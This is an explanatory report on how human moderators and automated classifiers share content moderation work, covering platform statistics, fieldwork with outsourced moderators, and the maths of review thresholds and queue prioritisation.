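# Field research on how human moderators and automated classifiers moderate content together

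## What commercial content moderation is and how its layers fit together

Commercial content moderation is the paid screening of user posts against a platform's rules. The term comes from Sarah Roberts, a scholar who did early fieldwork with paid moderators, and it excludes volunteers who moderate forums. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and their competitors all use both people and software. Moderators look at a post and decide whether it breaks a rule. The software consists largely of classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break one.

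Platform staff write the rules and run the operation, usually in a department called trust and safety. Much of the reviewing goes to vendors, outsourcing companies that employ moderators on a platform's behalf. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) names Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs among them and describes the typical job as reviewing hundreds of posts a day, at a few seconds each, for low pay and under complicated rules that change often. Platforms send much of this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, while the guidelines and algorithms come largely from the Global North (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, *Inside content moderation*). Former vendor workers in Kenya have said they were paid $1.50 an hour, according to HuffPost Greece's *Meta*. Data workers, some hired through online marketplaces such as MTurk, don't review live posts but label example posts so that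 engineers can train classifiers on them.

### One photograph, from upload to appeal

If a user posts a news agency photograph of a soldier shooting a man dead in the street, with a caption saying where it happened, the post is probably journalism. With a different caption, the same picture could be a threat or a boast, and a viewer who scrolls past without reading the caption sees only gore. Newspaper editors have long made this kind of choice about images of war, but they make it before printing and for a few pictures at a time.

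TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general, describes nearly the whole path such a post takes. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook orders the work. The two companies differ in detail, so the description below is a composite.

The first checks run before anyone else can see the post. One of them is hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and looks for it on lists of forbidden material. For child sexual abuse images, TikTok takes its lists from outside bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Meta also matches uploads against material it has previously found to break its own rules, and typically removes exact or near-identical copies. The news photograph is not on any child-abuse list. But if a moderator removed the same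 picture last week from an account that was celebrating the death, the company may now hold its fingerprint. Because the fingerprint doesn't include the caption, the newspaper's copy could be removed too.

If nothing matches, classifiers score the upload. TikTok uses vision models to detect objects such as weapons, text models to analyze captions and hashtags, and audio models. When the score passes a high threshold, the software removes the post automatically. TikTok says it reserves this for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. When the software detects a possible violation with less confidence, it sends the post to a moderator. The thresholds a company sets therefore largely determine what moderators see. A picture of a rifle and a body will probably score high for graphic violence, whatever its purpose.

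Facebook's software can demote a post instead of removing it, which leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people. In the European Union in the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted 284,781 posts as violent or graphic, nearly 11 times the 26,177 it removed. The software made all of these demotions without a moderator.

If the photograph goes to human review, it joins a review queue, the ordered list of posts waiting for a moderator. Facebook ranks its queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, so a widely shared post showing a killing should reach a moderator well before an old insult. Posts also enter the queue when users report them or, on TikTok, when they have drawn so many views that the company wants to check them again.

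A moderator reviews each post against the enforcement guidelines, the detailed internal instructions behind the public rules. Software has often marked up the material already. TikTok's tool picks out items in video frames that may break a rule, and Facebook's can highlight slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. After the moderator decides, the next post loads. A colleague may later re-check the decision in a quality audit, where the employer uses a sample of each moderator's work to calculate an accuracy score.

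Some cases instead go to a more senior or specialised team, which is called escalation. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company keeps highly sensitive posts about journalism and activism with its most specialised reviewers. The photograph benefits from this only if a person or program has already recognised it as journalism.

If TikTok removes the picture, it tells the user why and offers an appeal, which goes to a moderator. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gave users in the EU the right to contest decisions through platforms' internal channels. They have since contested 165 million decisions, and platforms have reversed 30% of those, by the European Commission's count. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so the 30% is a poor guide to the decisions that nobody contested.

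### Sorting into categories that someone else wrote

The matching software, the classifier, the moderator and the appeals reviewer each classify the photograph into one of a fixed set of categories that they did not design. The platform designed most of these categories. The Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions.

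The public record of a moderation decision contains little detail. EU law requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each restriction in an open database. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) is an entry for a post that TikTok removed after a user reported it. It gives the ground as "Harassment and Bullying" and begins the explanation with the general wording of the rule, but neither field shows what the poster had written.

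Moderators and classifiers also depend on each other's earlier decisions. TikTok feeds moderators' decisions back into its machine learning models, so each one can become a label, a recorded decision that engineers use to train or test a classifier. Classifiers, in turn, pick out most of the posts that moderators see. If a classifier misses some kind of abuse, moderators see few examples of it and produce few labels that could correct the classifier. User reports and the re-checking of popular posts can bring missed abuse to moderators, but only when somebody notices the post.

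Measurements of how much prohibited content a platform carries also depend on how reviewers label it. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and altered review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample. Meta says it will use AI tools for this measurement in its next reports.

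### Counting the mistakes

A hypothetical set of 10,000 posts illustrates the usual measures. If 100 of the posts break a rule, the prevalence of rule-breaking is 1%. The system removes 80 posts, of which 72 break the rule and 8 do not.

- The 8 permitted posts that came down are wrongful removals, or false positives.
- The 28 rule-breaking posts still up are misses, or false negatives.
- Precision, the share of removed posts that deserved removal, is 72 out of 80, or 90%.
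- Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught, is 72 out of 100, or 72%.

The same result can sound excellent or mediocre depending on whether mistakes are measured against all posts or only against removals. Only 8 posts in 10,000 were removed by mistake, which is under 0.1%, but those mistakes made up one in ten removals. Meta has published figures of both kinds. In its H1 2026 report, wrongful removals were below 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta gave precision, the share of removals that were correct, as above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook alone, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

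Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because rule-breaking is rare. A system that removed none of the 10,000 posts would be right 99% of the time and have a recall of zero. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the EU filings of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated systems. YouTube's figures for user content were close to those of the system that removes nothing, with an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015. The platforms probably did not all calculate recall in the same way, since TikTok, Snapchat and X each reported more than 0.93. Recall is also the hardest of these measures for outsiders to check, because they have to look for violations among the posts that the system let through.

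### From user flags to automatic removal

Early platforms relied on users to flag problem posts, which staff then handled much like customer service complaints. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 pushed companies towards fixed procedures by requiring them to have a formal process for handling copyright complaints. The name "trust and safety" was in use by 1999, and eBay was an early adopter. Blackwell describes teams that often formed in a crisis and wrote down their rules only later, as their companies grew. Growing companies also hired vendors, because users soon flagged more posts than a small in-house team could read.

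Classifiers then took over much of the work of finding content that might break the rules, and later much of the work of deciding what to do about it. HuffPost Greece dates Meta's first automated moderation tool, aimed at violent extremism, to 2017. In one quarter of 2022, TikTok's automated systems removed about 48 million of the 113 million videos it took down, or 42%, according to The Verge Today's *Tiktok transparency report moderation 113 million videos*, so people still made a large part of the decisions. User reports were already a minor source of cases, since nearly 96% of the removals that quarter came before any user had reported the video.

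Automation has not grown steadily everywhere. After buying Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk cut half its staff, including nearly a third of its trust and safety team. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would sharply reduce automated detection and demotion, citing free expression. It has since turned back towards automation, and by June 2026 AI was doing about half of its content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

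### Workforce and automation in 2026

Nobody publishes a reliable worldwide count of moderators. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, an industry body, estimates that more than 100,000 people work in the field, and Meta has reported a "safety and security" team of 40,000, but both numbers include people who are not moderators.

TikTok gives more precise figures in its European filings. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today's report on its August disclosure. That was 64 more than six months earlier but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had in early 2024. TikTok has 189 million monthly users in the EU, or roughly 50,000 per moderator. Language coverage was uneven even when it had more moderators. Euronews (2024) found that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

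Over the same half-year, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. People had a part in the remaining removals, some six million. Worldwide, automated systems took down 178.0 million of the 184.0 million videos that TikTok removed in the first quarter of 2026, or 97%, and the company later reinstated 8.8 million, according to IT-Online. IT-Online put the automated share at 87% one quarter earlier. The share rose ten points while total removals grew by only 5%, which may reflect new tools or a new way of counting.

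TikTok also reports a "proactive" rate of 99.3%, according to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos*. This is the share of removals made before any user reported the video, and a moderator may well have made the decision.

Comparisons between platforms are less reliable. Trujillo and colleagues compared the companies' summary reports with the individual decisions the companies had filed in the EU database. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual although it had made them almost instantly, which the researchers call implausible. TikTok's report and database entries agreed fairly well on the share of automation, so its trend over time deserves more confidence than any ranking of companies.

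A platform-wide average also hides large differences between rules. Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU, covering January to June 2025, give the automated part of removals for each one:

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 44% |
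| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All removals, including other rules | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Spam makes up nearly half of the total, and without it the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. The automated share is lowest where the decision depends on who is speaking to whom and with what intent. The photograph of the killing could fall under any of the last four rules in the table, depending on its caption.

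## How researchers have gained access to the work

Removal figures like Facebook's show how many posts were taken down under each rule and how many of those the software handled alone, but not how moderators decide whether a caption is a threat or how long they have to decide. Researchers have mostly had to learn this from moderators, whose employers usually make them sign nondisclosure agreements. Outsiders' knowledge therefore depends a good deal on which moderators were willing to talk and who managed to find them.

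### Sarah Roberts's interviews

In the summer of 2010 Roberts, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, read a newspaper article about Caleris, a call centre company in Iowa whose employees screened users' uploads for other firms. She asked friends and professors who studied the internet, and none of them knew anything about the job. The dissertation that followed, *Behind the Screen* (2014), contains what she believed to be the first evidence that any academic study had gathered from the workers themselves.

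She began by putting up flyers in Iowa and talking to local librarians, but nobody volunteered. She thought employers might have warned their staff off after the press coverage. So she turned to her own acquaintances, and sent cold emails to moderation companies that she had found through Google. Between June 2012 and January 2013 this produced seven interviews:

- three with current and former contract workers at a large Silicon Valley social media company, which she called MegaTech;
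- two at a Canadian firm that moderates for other companies, with its chief operations officer and with a moderator based in Scotland;
- two with people who had worked at a digital news company on the US East Coast, one as a community manager and one as an executive.

Several of the moderators were violating confidentiality agreements by talking to Roberts, so she changed their names and those of their employers. She avoided asking about the worst thing they had seen, to spare them further distress, though it often came up anyway. Some told her that the job did them no real harm and then described how it was affecting them, which a questionnaire might have missed.

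Roberts also studied how moderation companies advertised themselves. Caleris used the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India", while firms in the Philippines promoted their workers' knowledge of American English and popular culture. She concluded that these companies were selling their workers' cultural knowledge.

From this material she sorted the work into four types of worksite. In-house moderators work on the platform's premises, though often on temporary contracts or as employees of an outside agency. Boutique firms manage other companies' online presence and moderate the comments. Call centres offer round-the-clock moderation alongside telephone support. Microlabour websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk pay by the item, and in 2011 a worker could earn as little as one cent for a decision on one image. A platform can use several of these at once, so findings about its in-house team may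 not apply to the people who do most of its reviewing.

All seven of the dissertation's interviewees came from in-house or boutique settings, a gap Roberts acknowledged and partly filled in her 2019 book, also called *Behind the Screen*, after eight years of fieldwork. Gerrard's (2020) *Book review* lists interviews from Silicon Valley, Canada, Mexico, India, the Philippines and rural Iowa, where Roberts may have had more success on a later attempt. Another reviewer, Akgul, describes Roberts's meetings with five call centre moderators in Metro Manila. One had a quota of 150 cases an hour, and a colleague remembered when it had been 100. The workers partly blamed the increase on cheaper competition from India. Their team had meanwhile shrunk from 105 people to 24.

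The book's main findings concern employment as much as moderation. MegaTech's moderators were mostly recent graduates who were still unsure what the work involved after their job interviews. They then had to apply rules they sometimes thought were wrong. One was distressed to learn that MegaTech did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. Moderators at boutique firms had to switch opinions from client to client, since one news site might favour gun control and the next oppose it. Gerrard considers Roberts's most significant result to be the mental health problems she found at every type of worksite. Roberts argued that short contracts without full health benefits helped companies deny responsibility for harm that took time to appear. Her interviews are good evidence that such harm happens and of how workers experience it, but not of how common it is, because she had neither a random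 sample nor a comparison group.

### Sana Ahmad's fieldwork in India

Ahmad, a doctoral researcher in Berlin, studied the vendors. Before her fieldwork, she complained in *A risk worth taking* (2018) that companies treated moderation as an industrial secret and that researchers had no access to their policies or workers. She then spent three and a half months in India in early 2019. She reports 38 interviews of about an hour each in *Within and Without* (2019), but 35 in a later chapter, *Who moderates my social media?* (2023), and doesn't explain the difference. Nine of the 35 were with moderators and three with "content operators", who moderate or supervise freelancers at Indian and regional social media firms. The rest were with vendor managers, domestic social media companies, trade unions and civil society groups.

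Ahmad had difficulty finding moderators because few people in the Indian outsourcing industry used the term "content moderation". Vendors used job titles such as "process executive" or "system analyst" instead. She found most of the workers on a professional networking website and met the others through introductions. She also faced gendered behaviour and bias from some interviewees. No international platform took part, so her account of how platforms treat vendors comes from the vendors' side.

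That account focuses on the service level agreement, a contract that divides the work between platform and vendor and sets measurable targets for volume and time. The platform keeps control of moderation policies, training and software standards. The vendor handles wages, leave and workplace disputes, and does most of the hiring. Most agreements cover a single project, so the platform can easily expand or shrink its workforce.

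A moderator's authority also depends on the contract. Some contracts allow moderators to delete a post and ban the user, while others only allow them to tag the post with the rule it seems to break, and a quality analyst or team leader may make the final decision. Moderators with the same job title may therefore do quite different work, so it is risky to generalise from one vendor.

Vendors warn moderators who miss their monthly targets, then move them to simpler work, and eventually dismiss them. The platform takes no part in disputes between moderators and vendors, although it sets many of the standards that lead to them. Ahmad sees this as an imbalance of power running from platform to vendor to worker. The moderators she met mostly adapted or looked for a better job elsewhere in the industry, and few resisted openly. Her completed doctoral research is *Ground Control* (2023). Other work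 in India has looked more closely at how moderators decide individual cases.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Users who know the exact rules can post material that stops just short of breaking them, and angry users could target moderators whose names become public. But the agreements that vendors ask moderators to sign can impose much more secrecy than these reasons justify.

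Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, obtained two non-disclosure agreements through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. People outside Europe can use it too, if the organisation has an EU establishment or moves personal data into or out of the EU. Five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria filed requests with two vendors, Sama and Teleperformance. After months of correspondence, four received a contract or appointment letter. The two who had worked for Sama also received their non-disclosure agreements, which the company had not given them when it hired them.

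Sama's agreements defined confidential information to include information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. The researchers read this as barring workers from discussing their own hours, tasks and performance standards. The duty lasted for five years after workers left, and the company could seek a court order against anyone who broke it. A moderator who left in 2021 would not be free to speak until 2026, when much of what she knew about the software would be out of date.

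The recovered documents also support what Ahmad heard in India about job titles. One Teleperformance worker who moderated content was officially a Swahili customer service representative. Sama gave another worker a description of duties that did not include the words "content moderation". Documents like these are stronger evidence than a worker's memory of what she signed. But the study covers only five people, who had already spoken publicly about their jobs, and the researchers do not claim that these workers are representative. The records were also incomplete. Teleperformance told one worker that it deletes performance reviews and attendance records after an employee has been off its system for more than 12 or 20 months.

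### Unions and worker-led research

Researchers can reach moderators through unions, campaign groups and online groups rather than through an employer. Kloiber, in *Care Work and Endurance*, describes a meeting of 50 moderators in March 2023 at the Berlin offices of the German union ver.di, where many of them met for the first time. Her organisation, SUPERRR Lab, co-hosted it. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed data workers in Kenya through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. Surveying workers this way is quick and fairly safe for them, but it only reaches people who have chosen to join the channel.

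The Data Workers' Inquiry goes further and pays workers to do the research. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) describe the project in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Between 2023 and 2025 they paid 25 data workers, including content moderators, €35 an hour, the rate for an entry-level researcher at a German university. After training in research methods, each worker chose a question, interviewed colleagues and decided how to present the results. Together they produced 21 works, including reports, podcasts, comics and documentaries.

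Three of these researchers moderated Facebook and Instagram for the vendor Telus Digital in Germany. They decided to name Telus and Meta in a podcast despite their non-disclosure agreements. To protect them, the project used pseudonyms, distorted their voices, and had lawyers check the podcast before release. They also recorded it in German because their accents in English might have identified them.

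Miceli told the news site netzpolitik.org, in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, that worker-researchers know what to ask and win their colleagues' trust immediately. But collecting accounts of abuse retraumatised some of the researchers, and one organiser wrote on the Data Workers' Inquiry website that the project should have brought in a therapist sooner. The project also accepted only people already involved in organising workers, partly because they were better prepared for the risks. They are likely to know a lot about workplace grievances, but unlikely to include moderators who found the job tolerable.

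### Five kinds of evidence compared

Most of the research described so far comes from interviews outside the company. The other main sources of evidence can each provide something that interviews lack.

| Evidence | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observation inside a company | Pace, shortcuts and what people do without thinking to mention it | The company decides who gets in and what they see |
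| Interviews outside the company | How workers understand the job, including what employers would rather hide | Relies on memory and on volunteers |
| Testimony in lawsuits | Specific events, sometimes with documents that a court has forced out | Each side selects what helps its case, and a settlement can keep the rest private |
| Leaks to journalists | The exact wording of internal rules on a given date | The rules alone don't reveal how moderators applied them |
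| Platform statistics | Scale and change over time | The company chooses the categories, and totals hide individual decisions |

Observation is the rarest of these, at least at the large Western platforms, though researchers have managed it at Chinese ones. Companies that cooperate with researchers may also change in response. Tighanimine and colleagues recount how Fairwork, a project that scores employers on working conditions, examined Sama with the company's help. Sama at first met none of the project's standards. It then introduced 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the next evaluation. The changes were probably good for the workers, but they make Sama less representative of vendors that nobody has inspected.

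Lawsuits, mainly against Meta and its vendors, have made individual moderators' accounts public. This testimony is most useful for establishing what happened to a particular person. It is much weaker evidence about a typical day, because claimants have no reason to describe shifts on which nothing went wrong.

The best-known early leak came in 2012, when people who had moderated Facebook through the online marketplace oDesk passed internal manuals to the journalist Adrian Chen. Roberts used the manuals to show which kinds of material, including animal abuse and racist imagery, were common enough to need their own procedures. Facebook soon published a diagram of how it handled user reports, but the diagram left out how many posts went through the process and the reviewers' working conditions.

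Statistics, by contrast, cover everything a platform removed but give little detail about how it was removed. Ahmad noted that platforms' reports showed hate speech declining without establishing whether moderators or software had caused the decline. The EU filings now separate automated from human decisions, though for some companies those figures contradict each other.

### Who is missing, and what has gone out of date

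The samples are small. Roberts's dissertation is based on seven interviews, and only 12 of Ahmad's 35 interviews were with people who moderated or supervised moderation. TikTok alone has more than 3,700 moderators for the EU. Studies can also overlap. The five former workers who helped write the GDPR study also worked on *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

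Former workers are over-represented because current ones have more to lose. People who have quit, been dismissed or joined a campaign probably have more complaints than those who stayed. Employers can bias the sample the other way. Roberts, for example, found her moderator in Scotland on a list of contacts that the moderator's boss had provided. Journalists also choose whom to feature. According to Kloiber, many of the first press reports in Germany featured white men, and other moderators' stories went untold.

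Findings about the technology go out of date fastest. In 2014 Roberts judged that automatic image recognition was too difficult and expensive for large-scale review. By early 2026 TikTok's software was making 97% of the company's video removals. Her account of outsourcing, short contracts and secrecy is much less dated, since Ahmad found similar arrangements in 2019 and contracts obtained through the GDPR requests document them.

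Some contradictions between studies may also reflect differences in time and place. Moderators and vendor managers told Ahmad that software caught child sexual abuse material before it reached human queues. But a moderator in *The Cleaners*, a 2018 documentary about moderators in Manila, describes seeing such material and telling a team leader that they could not carry on (recounted in Baek's *Ignored and Deleted*, 2022). Both accounts could be accurate, because the moderators may have worked for different platforms and because hash matching only finds copies of files that someone has already identified.

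Very few studies follow the same posts through both the classifier and the moderator, and this is the largest gap in the research. Suppose moderators say that most of the posts in their hate speech queue are harmless. The platform may have set the classifier's threshold too low, users may be reporting posts they merely dislike, or the moderators may be reading the rule more narrowly than its authors intended. A researcher can't tell which from interviews alone, and would also need the classifier's score for each post, the moderator's decision and reasons, and the guidelines in force that day. Usually only the platform can put all of this together.

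## How classifiers decide what moderators see

So few posts break a rule that even a good classifier flags more permitted posts than forbidden ones. A queue full of harmless posts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is bad. The platform has to choose how many of these false alarms its moderators should look at, which it does mainly by setting two thresholds.

The software removes posts that score above the upper threshold and leaves up those that score below the lower one, and no person looks at either group. Only the posts in between go to moderators.

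Moderators nearly always agree with the software about posts with very high or very low scores, so checking posts with scores in the middle of the range is more likely to change the outcome. Platforms have to choose which posts moderators check because there are far too many for people to read. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 moderators. That is four million posts per moderator per month, or more than 11,000 hours of work at ten seconds per post.

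Some posts reach a moderator even after the software has removed them. Lykouris and Weng summarise *QUEST* (2021), which describes a queue simulator that Facebook used. In that system, the software could remove a borderline post and still send it for review, depending on the type of post, its views and whether its score fell below a limit that staff had set by hand. A user report doesn't guarantee that a moderator will see the post. Meta says its software handles some reports without a moderator and may take no action.

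### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Users upload 1,000,000 posts in a day, and 5,000 of them break a rule. The lower threshold flags 4,500 of the rule-breaking posts, along with 19,900 permitted ones. The upper threshold then removes 3,000 of the rule-breaking posts and 199 of the permitted ones. Moderators receive the remaining 21,201 flagged posts, of which 1,500 break a rule and 19,701 are permitted. At 10 seconds each, that is about 59 hours of work.

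Only 7.1% of the posts in the moderators' queue break a rule, so a moderator reviews about 13 permitted posts for every one that should come down. The classifier performs well by most standards, flagging 90% of rule-breaking posts and only 2% of permitted ones. But permitted posts outnumber rule-breaking ones by 199 to 1, so most of the posts it flags are permitted. The classifier also removes some posts automatically before the queue forms. Because 94% of those removals are correct, they lower the share of rule-breaking posts left for moderators.

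The workload depends little on how much abuse there is. If the number of rule-breaking posts fell by half, to 2,500, and the classifier kept the same error rates, the queue would shrink only to about 20,500 posts and 57 hours of work. The share of the queue that broke a rule would drop to 3.7%. Moderators might well conclude that the classifier had got worse, even though the share dropped because users broke fewer rules.

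The next table shows what happens when the platform moves one threshold at a time. The figures are again invented, and they assume that moderators judge every post correctly, which in practice they don't.

| Setting | Removed automatically: rule-breaking / permitted | Posts sent to moderators | Share of queue breaking a rule | Hours of review | Rule-breaking posts nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
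| Starting point | 3,000 / 199 | 21,201 | 7.1% | 59 | 500 |
| Lower threshold set lower | 3,000 / 199 | 41,301 | 4.1% | 115 | 300 |
| Lower threshold set higher | 3,000 / 199 | 10,751 | 9.3% | 30 | 1,000 |
| Upper threshold set higher | 2,500 / 50 | 21,850 | 9.2% | 61 | 500 |

Lowering the lower threshold catches 200 more rule-breaking posts, but moderators have to review 20,100 more posts to find them. That is about 100 reviews, or 17 minutes of work, for each additional rule-breaking post. Raising the threshold halves the moderators' work but doubles the number of rule-breaking posts missed. A platform can therefore cut its spending on moderators by raising the threshold, and its users and moderators might not notice.

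Raising the upper threshold adds little to moderators' workload, less than two hours, and cuts wrongful automatic removals from 199 to 50. However, 500 rule-breaking posts that the software would have removed at once now wait for a moderator. This delay may not matter much if the queue moves quickly, but a post that spreads within an hour can do most of its damage before a moderator reviews it.

### Meta's change of thresholds in 2025

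Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one to two of every ten enforcement actions in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. In early 2025 the company raised the thresholds for automatic removal and in some cases began to require several layers of review before removing content. It also took automated systems that made too many mistakes offline while it worked on them. By its own count, mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025.

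Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, a relative increase of roughly 30 to 50%. Meta attributes this partly to more sharing and partly to its own work to reduce mistakes. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to a spike in sharing in March. The company calls both increases small, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that even small increases can be noticeable on a platform with billions of posts a day.

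Wrongful removals fell and misses rose, as the worked example would predict. But the thresholds may not account for all of the change, because Meta changed several things at once, and its cutback in automated detection also left many less severe violations for users to report. The company also doesn't say how far it moved any threshold.

Meta's later figures are hard to compare with its December estimate. That estimate, one to two mistakes in ten actions, would mean a precision of 80 to 90%. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 look somewhat better, but they cover "all removals", in the company's words as quoted by Social Media Today. If those include the spam attacks that the December estimate left out, some of the apparent improvement could come from adding many easy decisions.

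### Ranking by severity, reach and likelihood

A post's position in the queue matters as much as whether it is there at all. Facebook's moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. Meta now says this was wasteful, because many reports concerned minor or plainly harmless posts, and the decisions often did little to improve the software. By 2020 the company had stopped reviewing reports in the order they arrived and instead ranked them together with posts its software had found, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020).

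The reasoning goes back at least to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), which calculates the total impact of forbidden content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. Meta now ranks content by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation, but doesn't say how it weights them.

*QUEST* describes a system that gave each post a review value based on its predicted views, its predicted severity and the time a review would take. Lykouris and Weng describe a 2022 system, deployed at Meta, that multiplied predicted severity by predicted future views plus a constant. Severity counted as zero if a post broke no rule, so predicted severity already accounted for the likelihood that the post broke one.

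To see how such a formula orders the queue, suppose that the news agency photograph of the killing has a 30% chance of breaking the rule on graphic violence, a severity of 10 on the platform's scale and 50,000 expected further views. Its value is 0.3 × 10 × 50,000, or 150,000. An insult with a 90% chance of breaking a rule, a severity of 2 and 500 expected views has a value of 900. (Both calculations ignore the constant.) The moderator gets the photograph first, although it probably breaks no rule and the insult very likely does.

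This is a sensible way to reduce how often people see forbidden material, but it works less well for harm that doesn't grow with the audience. A threat that only its target will read has very few expected views. The platform can compensate by giving threats a high severity rating, and the constant in the 2022 formula keeps the value of a little-seen post from falling to zero. Somebody has to choose these numbers, so one of the main inputs to the ranking is a policy decision, even though the ranking looks like a measurement. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it couldn't numerically compare the impact of terrorist propaganda with that of child abuse images, and could only sort harms into categories and prioritise them.

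Reach also affects whether a moderator sees the post. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* reports that Ryan Barnes, a Facebook product manager, told reporters the company expected to use more automation for less severe violations, especially if the post wasn't spreading quickly. At the time, the company still said that all violations received substantial human review. The policy assigns moderators to the posts where mistakes would reach the most people, so software is more likely to judge posts by users with few followers. Sorting the queue by severity also means that moderators see a higher concentration of the most distressing posts.

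Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, last updated in January 2022, says that automation first sends a post to people with the right language and subject knowledge, and then ranks it. In the system that *QUEST* describes, when a moderator became free, the software picked a queue that she had the skills for and gave her the highest-value post in it. Staff could reserve a percentage of capacity for particular queues so that those queues didn't go unread. The moderator could keep or remove the post, transfer it to another queue or put it back.

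A serious post in a language with too few moderators may therefore wait longer than a trivial one in English. TikTok, for example, had six Estonian moderators, and changing how posts were ranked could not have made them review posts faster.

### When the queue outgrows its staff

Suppose the platform in the worked example has eight moderators, each of whom reviews posts for seven hours a day. Together they can review 20,160 posts a day, but 21,201 enter the queue, leaving 1,041 unreviewed each day. After 30 days the backlog is more than 31,000 posts, or about a day and a half of work for the team. If moderators took posts in order of arrival, every new post would then wait about a day and a half, including the most dangerous. If they take posts by rank, they review the highest-ranked ones quickly but may never reach the lowest-ranked.

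Lykouris and Weng built a mathematical model of this problem. Their work is part of research on learning to defer, which studies when a program should hand a case to a person. Most earlier research assumed that each handover carries a fixed penalty and gets an immediate answer. In Lykouris and Weng's model, answers are delayed because each post sent to review makes others wait.

Time in the model passes in short periods, and the software makes three decisions. When a post arrives, the software provisionally keeps or removes it and decides whether to put it in the review queue. At the end of each period, it picks the next post for review. The moderator who reviews a post learns whether it is harmful and corrects the provisional decision if necessary. Each post has a lifetime after which nobody views it, so reviewing it later has no value.

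Lykouris and Weng find two faults in fixed thresholds. The first is that a threshold decision depends only on the average harm of similar posts. In an invented example, half the posts of type A do 0.1 units of harm in each period they stay up and the other half do 0.1 units of good, so the average is zero, exactly on the borderline. In type B, nine posts in ten do 1 unit of good and the tenth does 5 units of harm. The average post does 0.4 units of good, so the software leaves the whole type up.

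A rule that sends posts with borderline averages to moderators will select type A posts, but reviewing a type B post is worth ten times as much. Without a review, the average loss from a type A post is only 0.05 per period, whether the software leaves it up or removes it. The average loss from leaving up a type B post is 0.5, because one time in ten it does 5 units of harm.

The other fault of a fixed band is that it doesn't adjust to how busy the moderators are. It sends them more posts than they can read on busy days and lets them run out on quiet days, even though some posts below the lower threshold would have been worth checking.

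Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes both faults into account. The software sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected loss per period if no moderator reviews the post, ℓ is the post's lifetime in periods, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a weight that the platform sets. With β at 0.1 and a lifetime of 100 periods, the left-hand side is 5 for type B and 0.5 for type A. The software would admit type B posts as long as no more than five were waiting, and a type A post only when none were. Nobody has to adjust a threshold by hand, because the growing queue raises the standard for admission by itself.

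They prove that relying on software alone, or sending everything to moderators, can produce losses that rise in proportion to a post's lifetime. Their own rule is measured against an idealised system with the same staff, and the guaranteed limit on its losses rises only with the square root of that lifetime. If posts live four times as long, the limit at most doubles. No fixed, non-random rule can improve on the square root.

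They also ran a simulation in which posts arrived at 0.6 per period, while the moderators could finish 0.45 reviews per period most of the time and 0.1 when short-staffed. The new rule stayed close to the idealised system for every lifetime they tried. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to the arrival rate and the number of staff but ignored the actual length of the queue. This suggests that a policy needs to account for the backlog even when it has a good staffing forecast.

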